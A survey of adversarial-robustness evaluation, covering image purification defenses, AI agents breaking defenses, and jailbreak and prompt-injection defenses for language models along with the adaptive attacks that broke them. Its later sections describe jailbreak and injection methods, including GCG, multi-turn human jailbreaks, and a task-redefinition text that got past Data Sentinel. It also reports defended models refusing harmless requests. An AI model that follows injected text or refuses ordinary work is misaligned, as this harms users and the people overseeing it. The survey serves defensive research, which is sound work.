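The estimate has barely changed since 2023, and doubling either the steps or the averaged runs changed Li and colleagues' result by less than half a point. DiffPure's accuracy is therefore probably close to 46% when it purifies each image once with fresh noise. (It was 42.75% when Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications.) At 46%, DiffPure is about as accurate under attack as the 2018 minimax-trained network, with slightly better clean accuracy and no attacks in training. It is almost 20 points below the minimax-trained network it had seemed to beat.

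DiffPure also lost its lead on ImageNet at 4/255. Its published accuracy with one common architecture was 40.93%, three points above the best minimax-trained rival, but Du and colleagues measured 22% on 100 images, 16 points below that rival. On CIFAR-10, for ℓ2 changes of 0.5, later measurements were closer to the published figure. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58%, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with a single purification.

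Some other purifiers lost much more accuracy. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, a diffusion defense, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. The purifier with 1,500 steps had a published accuracy of 54.9%, also under BPDA, but an attack using exact gradients reduced a slightly smoothed version to 6.08%. Hill, who had led the work on the original defense, took part in this attack.

### Whether secret randomness counts

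Liu and Wei fixed the purifier's random numbers so that the attack targeted exactly the function they would later test. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) independently proposed the same kind of test, and Liu and Wei cite its result of 16.8%.

One paper on randomised purifiers argues that averaging over the randomness does not make an attack fully adaptive. The attacker optimises against the average purifier but faces a single random draw, so the result resembles a transfer attack. In the paper's tests, the image change found by the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the change that worked best against the particular draw.

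But an attacker can use the best change for a particular draw of random numbers only if they know the draw in advance. The 2019 evaluation guidelines let a defender keep freshly drawn random numbers secret, so 46% is the relevant score under those guidelines. The 23.7% score applies if the random numbers leak or repeat, and it shows that part of the protection does not depend on secrecy. With the randomness fixed, the purifier shrinks a small neighbourhood of images to about a quarter of its radius, and the attacker's change usually shrinks with it. Adding noise strengthens this effect, and accuracy with fixed randomness rose from 0.1% with 10 noise steps to 35.3% with 150.

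Secret randomness offers less protection if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. An image that the defense misclassifies only 5% of the time will almost certainly fool it within 100 attempts. An evaluator who stops at the first success can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is on a single attempt. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack and classified the final images again with fresh noise, accuracy was 55.49%.

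The argument that purification protects against unforeseen attacks has also weakened. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes that are hard for denoisers to remove. Purification was supposed to handle this kind of attack. The result doesn't contradict the 46%, because DiffBreak does not keep within an ℓ∞ budget.

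Newer purifiers have moved closer to minimax training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on attacked images and gained 4.4 points on average over DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also adds adversarial changes to the diffusion model's training. Some designers now make their defenses easier to test. The purifier in *NADD* (2026) uses 38 denoising steps, few enough for an attacker to compute the full gradient.

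### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that takes little compute to train or run. It makes four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feeds the copies together into one network. The network then makes a prediction from each of several internal layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction often leaves predictions from earlier layers matching the original object.

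A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class, it then outputs a lower-ranked score, such as the third highest.

Suppose three layers give cat and dog the scores (5, 3), (4, 1) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled only the last layer. The average scores are 3 for cat and 8 for dog, so averaging picks dog. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is 0 for both classes here, so the scores stay the same. The median scores are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax picks cat.

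Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 score was level with the top three models at the time, and the CIFAR-100 score was five points above the best. Light adversarial training raised the scores to about 78% and 51%. They showed that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, which they took as further evidence of robustness. The same result suggested that the gradient was useful to an attacker, at least for large changes to the image.

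*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tests this claim on networks trained with the released code. Zhang, Schlarmann and others first checked the original attack by planting adversarial examples for it to find, and it passed only 60% of these tests. They then built a stronger attack in stages, using 100 test images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
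|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. CrossMax takes each class's score from one layer at a time. When an attack raises that layer's score for the wrong class, a different layer can take its place in the ranking, which abruptly changes the gradient. k-winners-take-all had a similar problem. The random noise and shifts also made the loss surface spiky, and averaging partly smoothed it.

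In the first version of this re-evaluation, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the allowed size. The table shows the corrected results. Zhang et al. now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

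The defense does retain some robustness, as Fort says, since an ordinary network would score about 0%. But 11% is far below the claimed 72%, so recognisable attack images are poor evidence of robustness. Nobody has re-tested the larger networks and the adversarially trained ones behind the highest claims, because they were not public.

### Defenses that are expensive at test time

Minimax training adds computation only during training, whereas purification adds it for every image classified. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a 7-step attack adds 70 million forward and backward passes to ordinary training, roughly as much work as 210 million forward passes. DiffPure runs its denoising network about 100 times per image, so it would exceed that amount after about two million images, or sooner if the denoising network is larger than the classifier. Nie and colleagues, who developed DiffPure,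 call it too slow for real-time use.

Most of this computation may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested a deterministic denoiser that can take steps of any size. With 100 steps, accuracy was 93.50% on clean images and 41.21% under attack. With one step, it was 91.80% and 41.41%. The other 99 steps added no measurable robustness, though they greatly increased the computation needed for exact attacks. Extra test-time computation can even reduce accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 49.28% for a defense called SODEF and 53.69% for its underlying classifier alone.

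Slow defenses are also difficult to test. Li and colleagues' attack runs the purifier 4,000 times for each image. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps processed 16 images per day on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the usual 512 images take 32 days on one GPU, and the full CIFAR-10 test set takes almost two years.

If evaluators fix the attacker's computing time, a designer can raise the score simply by making the defense slower. A fairer rule fixes how many times the attacker may run the complete defense, so the attacker's computing time grows with the defender's. This allowance is still modest, because an attacker may need only one successful image and can reuse it, while the defender has to purify every ordinary image as well. A defender could reasonably claim that an attack takes more computation than it is worth, but that claim needs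 a curve of accuracy against the attacker's computation to support it.

### AI agents as attackers

Tailored attacks also take a lot of expert time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this work unaided. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image defenses with public code and got the defenses from 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defense, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must alter the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

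Carlini and colleagues built an agent that first writes code to run the defense, then makes that code differentiable, then tries a single-step attack and finally PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published code, breaking 11 of the 51 implementations (21%), and it broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the published implementations. The researchers conclude that tests on tidy exercises can badly overstate what an agent can do with real research code.

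Most failures came before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 implementations running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. The single-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Misleading gradients were a harder problem, and the agent never found a fix when PGD could follow a gradient but the gradient didn't help the attack.

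These results are from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Carlini and colleagues noted at the time that agents' scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix problems in real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Getting old code to run is the same kind of work. An attempt on one defense cost $0.51 to $3.74, so re-testing every new defense would be affordable even with a moderately reliable agent.

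### The leading image models in 2026

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached. It covered more than 120 models when Liu and colleagues used it to test their automatically built attack sets. The leading network for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 is still one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the minimax method, with a robust accuracy of about 74%. Training it would take about four months on a single GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second.

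The best accuracy has risen by about 27 points since 2018. Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training images, not from dropping the attack from training. Diffusion models contributed by generating some of those images. The network with 65.24% accuracy that DiffPure had seemed to beat was trained on generated images with the minimax method.

Deployed systems remain vulnerable despite these gains. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and submitted the resulting images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests of whether the images could make assistants misidentify people or get past filters for sexual content, these transfer attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six assistants. The assistants misperceived the images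 and answered according to what they perceived, so the attacks did not need to overcome their safety training.

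## Minimax training for language models and its cheaper rivals, 2023–2024

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Starting in 2023, some researchers tried to adapt minimax training to this problem, while others proposed defenses that needed less computation and soon scored better. These scores are harder to compare than scores on CIFAR-10, because text has no agreed perturbation budget and someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

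### No agreed budget for text

Changing every colour value in a photograph by 8/255 leaves it looking much the same, so its label should stay the same too. In text, the size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. Jailbreakers also don't have to stay close to an original input, since they can write whatever they like around the request. Evaluators therefore limit other things, such as the number of added tokens (words or pieces of words), queries or conversation turns.

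Attacks can be given a numerical limit if they alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. But *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed, whatever the defense. Limiting how far the embeddings could move helped little, because successful attacks barely changed their length or direction. The paper instead limits how many numbers the attacker controls. Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584 numbers per token, so an attacker with 3.125% of them can change the same 112 in every token. This gives a usable scale for comparing defenses, but most points on it don't correspond to anything a person could type.

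### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Image benchmarks compare the predicted class with the label, but jailbreak evaluations use a judge, usually another language model, to classify whether each answer complies with the harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Some checked for stock refusal phrases, and their attack success rates could vary by up to 30% with the model's output limit. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses a judge trained for the task. The judge counts any clear attempt to comply as a success for the attack, even if the answer is wrong, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent.

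Automated judges can still overstate attack success by up to 213%, according to a human study in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). At that rate, an attack that succeeds 15% of the time would score 47%. Such false alarms are a new source of error because they can make a model look less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack can only make it look more robust. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) also point to small datasets and inconsistent methods, and argue that these problems together sometimes make a fair comparison impossible.

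### The cost of searching over words

PGD changes each pixel value in small steps, but tokens have no intermediate values. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 32,000, too many to try them all.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends a string to a request and edits that string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement (Zou et al., 2023). GCG uses the gradient only to find tokens that might be worth swapping, then runs the model on a batch of edited strings and keeps the best one (Derya and Sunar, *Revisiting JBShield*, 2026).

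With its published settings, GCG takes 500 steps and tries 512 strings at each, which requires 256,000 runs of the model for one request. The attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training took seven forward and backward passes per image. Mazeika and colleagues put one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters at 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. At that speed, the attacks alone would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, or nearly eight weeks on one GPU, for a training run of 500 updates with eight newly attacked requests each.

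### R2D2

To avoid this cost, Mazeika and colleagues borrowed an idea from free adversarial training and kept their attack strings from one update to the next. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), works like this:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening words that the attack aims for.
2. Draw eight of them and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
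3. Update the model's weights on the eight attacked prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts every 50 updates.

Two terms in the loss concern the attacked prompts:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Here f_θ(t | x) is the probability that the model answers the prompt x with the attacker's target words t. The first term is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. The second term rewards a fixed refusal. A third term, for ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

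Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for fresh attacks, but the attacks were also weaker. The whole run used 20,000 GCG steps, an average of 111 for each place in the pool, compared with 500 steps on one string in a standard test. The replacements also ended the optimization of many strings early.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks. R2D2 also trains against particular opening words, so attacks that reach the same answer another way may still work. Engstrom and colleagues had pointed to a similar weakness in adversarial logit pairing, which trained against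 attacks aimed at one wrong class at a time.

### Training against changes inside the model

Two methods from 2024 replace the search over words with PGD on the model's internal numbers. In outline, both find

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \log f_\theta\left(t \mid h_\ell(x)+\delta\right)$$

and then train the model to refuse when δ* is present, with another loss term to preserve its usefulness. Here h_ℓ(x) is the model's representation of the prompt after layer ℓ. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and others proposed, changes the embeddings (ℓ = 0). Latent adversarial training, from Sheshadri and others, changes the activations in later layers.

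Both methods need much less computation than R2D2. A ten-step attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas five GCG steps at the usual batch size take 2,560 forward passes. Sheshadri and others reported better robustness than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation. Xhonneux and others reported that training on embeddings made several models more resistant to attacks written in real text.

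The weakness of this approach is that ε corresponds poorly to real text. Some changes within ε match no possible prompt, so part of the training may be wasted, while a long jailbreak can push the model's activations much further than ε. A low loss within ε therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve by typing, and only tests with real text can show how well the training works against prompts.

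### Filters, paraphrasing and randomised copies

The cheapest rivals leave the model alone and process its input. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 50 if each token has a probability of 1/50 given the tokens before it. GCG's strings usually look like gibberish and have a far higher perplexity. In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the prompt, which destroys a string whose effect depends on its exact characters.

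SmoothLLM, which Robey and others proposed in 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. With ten copies, suppose an attack must work on at least six. An attack that survives the random changes in each copy 20% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting through, while one that survives 80% of the time has a 97% chance. The vote therefore suppresses fragile attacks but makes sturdy ones slightly more reliable, including harmful requests in plain English, which are still easy to understand with a few typos.

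All three defenses rely on a quirk of early attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, write that perplexity filters work only against non-adaptive attacks, and Derya and Sunar write that fluent prompts can get past both these filters and SmoothLLM. Attackers had also gotten past the image filters of 2017. Running SmoothLLM with ten copies also takes ten times the computation for every prompt, including harmless ones.

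### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues took a different approach. They argued that a model passes through certain internal states whenever it writes harmful text, whichever attack caused it, so a developer could disrupt those states without searching for attacks. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that should stay as they are. The loss is

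$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(r(x_s),\, r'(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r\left\| r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \right\|_2$$

where r and r′ are the internal representations in the original and the new model, x_s is a harmful text and x_r an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns harmful states away from their old direction until the two have nothing in common, and the second keeps ordinary states in place. During training, c_s falls by half while c_r rises from zero to match it.

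A model trained this way tends to break off or produce nonsense when it starts a harmful answer. Training took 150 updates, or 20 minutes on one A100, while R2D2 took nearly 400 times as much GPU time.

### The comparison with R2D2

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench:

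| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| **GCG** | **88.7%** | **7.8%** | **11.2%** |
| Translation into six other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP-T (machine-written prompts, reused) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
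| Unrestricted change to embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 does better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trained on, and against translation. Circuit breakers do better against every other attack, often by a wide margin. The headline average understates how vulnerable both are, because an attacker could pick the most effective of these attacks and succeed at least 23.3% of the time against circuit breakers and 68.7% of the time against R2D2. Circuit breakers still rank higher by this measure, but R2D2 is a weak stand-in for minimax training because it trains against one attack and only for a few steps at a time.

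The original model and the circuit-breaker model also outscored R2D2 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with 7.60 and 7.53 against 6.00. Some of this gap may come from R2D2's different starting point, a Mistral model without chat training. Mazeika and colleagues had scored the original chat model at only 6.5.

In a separate test on a model that also takes images as input, Zou and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps at a budget of 32/255. The original model complied 91.0% of the time, and the model with circuit breakers complied 14.3% of the time. They also tried adding an instruction to refuse unsafe questions to the original model. Without an attack, this cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0%, but under PGD it raised compliance from 91.0% to 96.2%.

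### Re-running the embedding attack

The table's results for the embedding attack should have raised suspicion. The attack had no limit on the size of its changes, yet it succeeded only 15.7% of the time on the Mistral model with circuit breakers and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model. The failure of an attack without such a limit is one of Athalye and colleagues' four warning signs of gradient masking.

Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test later in 2024 with three changes to the original attack. According to Derya and Sunar, the modified attack had a 100% success rate on both released models, up from 16% on one and 10% on the other.

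The new result shows that models with circuit breakers could still produce harmful answers if given the right input, whereas Zou and colleagues' central argument was that circuit breakers block harmful states however an attacker reaches them. They had presented the embedding attack as a proxy for the worst case, but had also called it "unrealistically strong", and the result does not show that a user typing text would succeed every time. It also doesn't put R2D2 ahead, since unrestricted embedding attacks seem to beat every method, and R2D2's 46.3% was probably far too low as well.

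The ranking of defenses can also depend on which attack settings a researcher tests. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tested embedding attacks in six configurations. One succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend, another defense that alters internal representations. A different configuration succeeded 12% of the time against circuit breakers and 2% against RepBend.

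Some early evidence also came from real text. The blog post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* tested the released Llama 3 model within days and got past the defense in four tries by changing the opening words that the attack aimed for. One reader objected in the comments that the researchers had tuned and tested the attack on the same single request. The reader wanted to know how much harder the attacker's job had become, and would have counted a fourfold increase in GCG runs per success as a strong result. One of the researchers replied that a single failure is informative when the claim is about the worst case. Both points are fair, but one example can't establish a success rate.

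### People with thirty minutes and several turns

Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defenses through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes each and no limit on the number of turns. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes. All four defenses used the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

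| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (trains refusals partway through answers) | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers plus other methods) | 0% in its designers' tests | 0% in its designers' tests | 70.4% |

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training score almost equally against automated attacks, but human attackers broke latent adversarial training much more often. Cygnet had the best automated score but did worse than plain circuit breakers against people. A successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

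Li and colleagues warn against using the table to compare people and programs directly. The people had several turns and several attempts, and could adjust the model's randomness, while some of the programs had access to the weights. Over 91% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but nobody asked the testers to try single-turn attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the extra turns. They also left out R2D2, the closest equivalent of minimax training, because it trains against a particular attack, so the best evidence on multi-turn attacks doesn't cover it.

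Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the human tests don't contradict it. But real users can send more than one message, and a defense that fails in longer conversations offers limited protection. Li and colleagues told the designers of all four defenses about the results before publishing, and received assistance and feedback from Zou and two others who worked on circuit breakers.

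### Old causes and new ones

Several of these failures repeat what happened with image classifiers. The embedding attack was badly tuned, the input filters were tested against attackers who didn't know about them, and training against a narrow attack gave only narrow robustness. Zou and colleagues trained harmfulness probes, small classifiers that spot harmful internal states. The probes cut average attack success on Llama 3 from 32.6% to between 6.8% and 9.0%, but the attacker didn't know about them either.

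Refusing harmless requests is the counterpart of losing clean accuracy, but it is harder to measure because developers can reasonably disagree about what a model should refuse, whereas a photograph of a cat has a correct label. On 500 ordinary requests to a chatbot, circuit breakers raised the Llama 3 model's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. On a set of harmless requests designed to sound suspicious, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found a rise from 4% to 38.5%. For Mistral, the rate on ordinary requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% with circuit breakers and was 10.6% with R2D2. Some commenters on the blog post saw little harm in refusing oddly worded requests. One of the researchers answered that making a model more prone to refuse is the easiest way to make it harder to attack, so part of the apparent robustness may come only from refusing more requests.

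Another new problem is that attack effort has no common unit. Image attacks can be compared by computing time and gradient steps, but there is no obvious way to compare half an hour of a skilled person's time with 256,000 runs of a model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* gives nearly all the attacks it compares the same number of answers from the target model, 512 per request. It also notes that language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack, partly because gradient attacks can't be used on closed models or on systems that add separate filters. As a candidate, it proposes a model that learns to write attacks from the target's answers and a judge's scores. Without an accepted standard, the most informative tests are still attacks tailored to each defense, like those that researchers ran against twelve language model defenses in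 2025.

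## Adaptive re-tests of language model defenses, 2025–2026

Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails or web pages and use tools on a user's behalf. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what a model reads to make it act against its user's wishes, for example by sending private data to a stranger. By 2025, many defenses existed against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their designers mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks run on a small budget.

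Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight prompt-injection defenses they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a larger team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, re-tested twelve defenses, including some against jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of the twelve, although the original papers for most of them reported rates near zero.

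### Four ways to attack twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: white-box, black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with only the final text. They assume the attacker has ample computing power at every level, because they wanted to know whether each defense works rather than how long it takes to break.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

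- **Gradients.** They ran GCG on only one defense, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model writes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training shifts the attacker's weights towards whatever scored well.
- **Search.** One language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The search gets up to 800 queries per scenario.
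- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent work, but nobody told them which defense it had, if any.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The table's "before" column gives either the designers' own figure or the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack template. The figures for the four filters and MELON come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

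| Defense | How it works | Before | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | 9.8% on average | 100% |
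| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret | almost no attacks missed | bypassed every time |
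| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because they tested each defense in its own set-up. The table does show which defenses had looked good because they were tested on fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign and PIGuard stopped nearly all of those attacks, but MetaSecAlign stopped few adaptive ones and PIGuard only some. PromptGuard and Model Armor had hardly looked good even against fixed attacks, since the fixed template succeeded only 30% of the time with no defense.

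A separate re-test found the same pattern, with lower attack success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. This re-test used a small model and 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so its rates are not comparable with those from the other re-test.

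### What the defenses did achieve

Results for different base models are more mixed than the headline figures. The table shows some of these results for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column covers only scenarios in which the attack eventually succeeded.

| Model and defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed template | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
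| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template every time without any defense, so even a useless defense added to it would have scored perfectly on the standard test. In the full results, the 1% for the prompting defenses similarly comes from applying Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate by only two points.

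PIGuard partly protected Gemini, but it blocked so much harmless material that the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks. It is unclear how much protection would remain if someone tuned the filter to a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite support this, since the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They expect that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break GPT-5 Mini too. That is likely, because each scenario got only one run and results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

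### Data Sentinel and the minimax label

Data Sentinel is the most instructive failure because it used minimax training. The defense gives a detector model a secret word, tells it to repeat the word and ignore the text that follows, and then shows it the suspicious input. If the model fails to repeat the word, the input has probably hijacked it. Training made the detector more sensitive to attacks designed to evade this check.

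A minimax objective protects only against the attacks that training covers. For images, these are all the changes within ε, and PGD seems to come close to the worst of them. Nobody has a comparable set for text, so in practice training covers only the attacks that the training loop's own attack method can find. If training brings the loss near zero, the model resists those attacks, but the objective does not limit the loss on other text.

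The reinforcement-learning attacker found a text that the defense's training had not covered. The text redefined the model's task so that doing the planted one looked like following instructions, rather than telling the model to drop its task. The detector still repeated its secret word, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attacker did badly until it had a few partial successes midway through its own training, then improved quickly, so an evaluation that stopped before then would have made the defense look robust.

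MELON also depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. On one Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. With a description, it soon found texts that have different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

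Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with minimax training of image classifiers, whose robustness also covers only the kinds of attack used in training. (They count circuit breakers among the defenses trained on existing attacks, though that method does not search for attacks.)

### Large budgets and unskilled attackers

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* criticizes these attacks for needing manual work for each defense and unrealistic amounts of computation. It adds that other researchers cannot repeat them because the code and the attacker model are not public.

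The point about repeatability is fair, but the one about computation applies mainly to reinforcement learning, which trains a new attacker for each defense. When the search attack worked, it took a median of 110 queries or fewer for every combination of model and defense, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker who can plant text in a calendar invitation may not get even 100 tries against someone else's agent, but could practise on a copy of it.

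As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded. However, this compares one run of a program with up to several hundred people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

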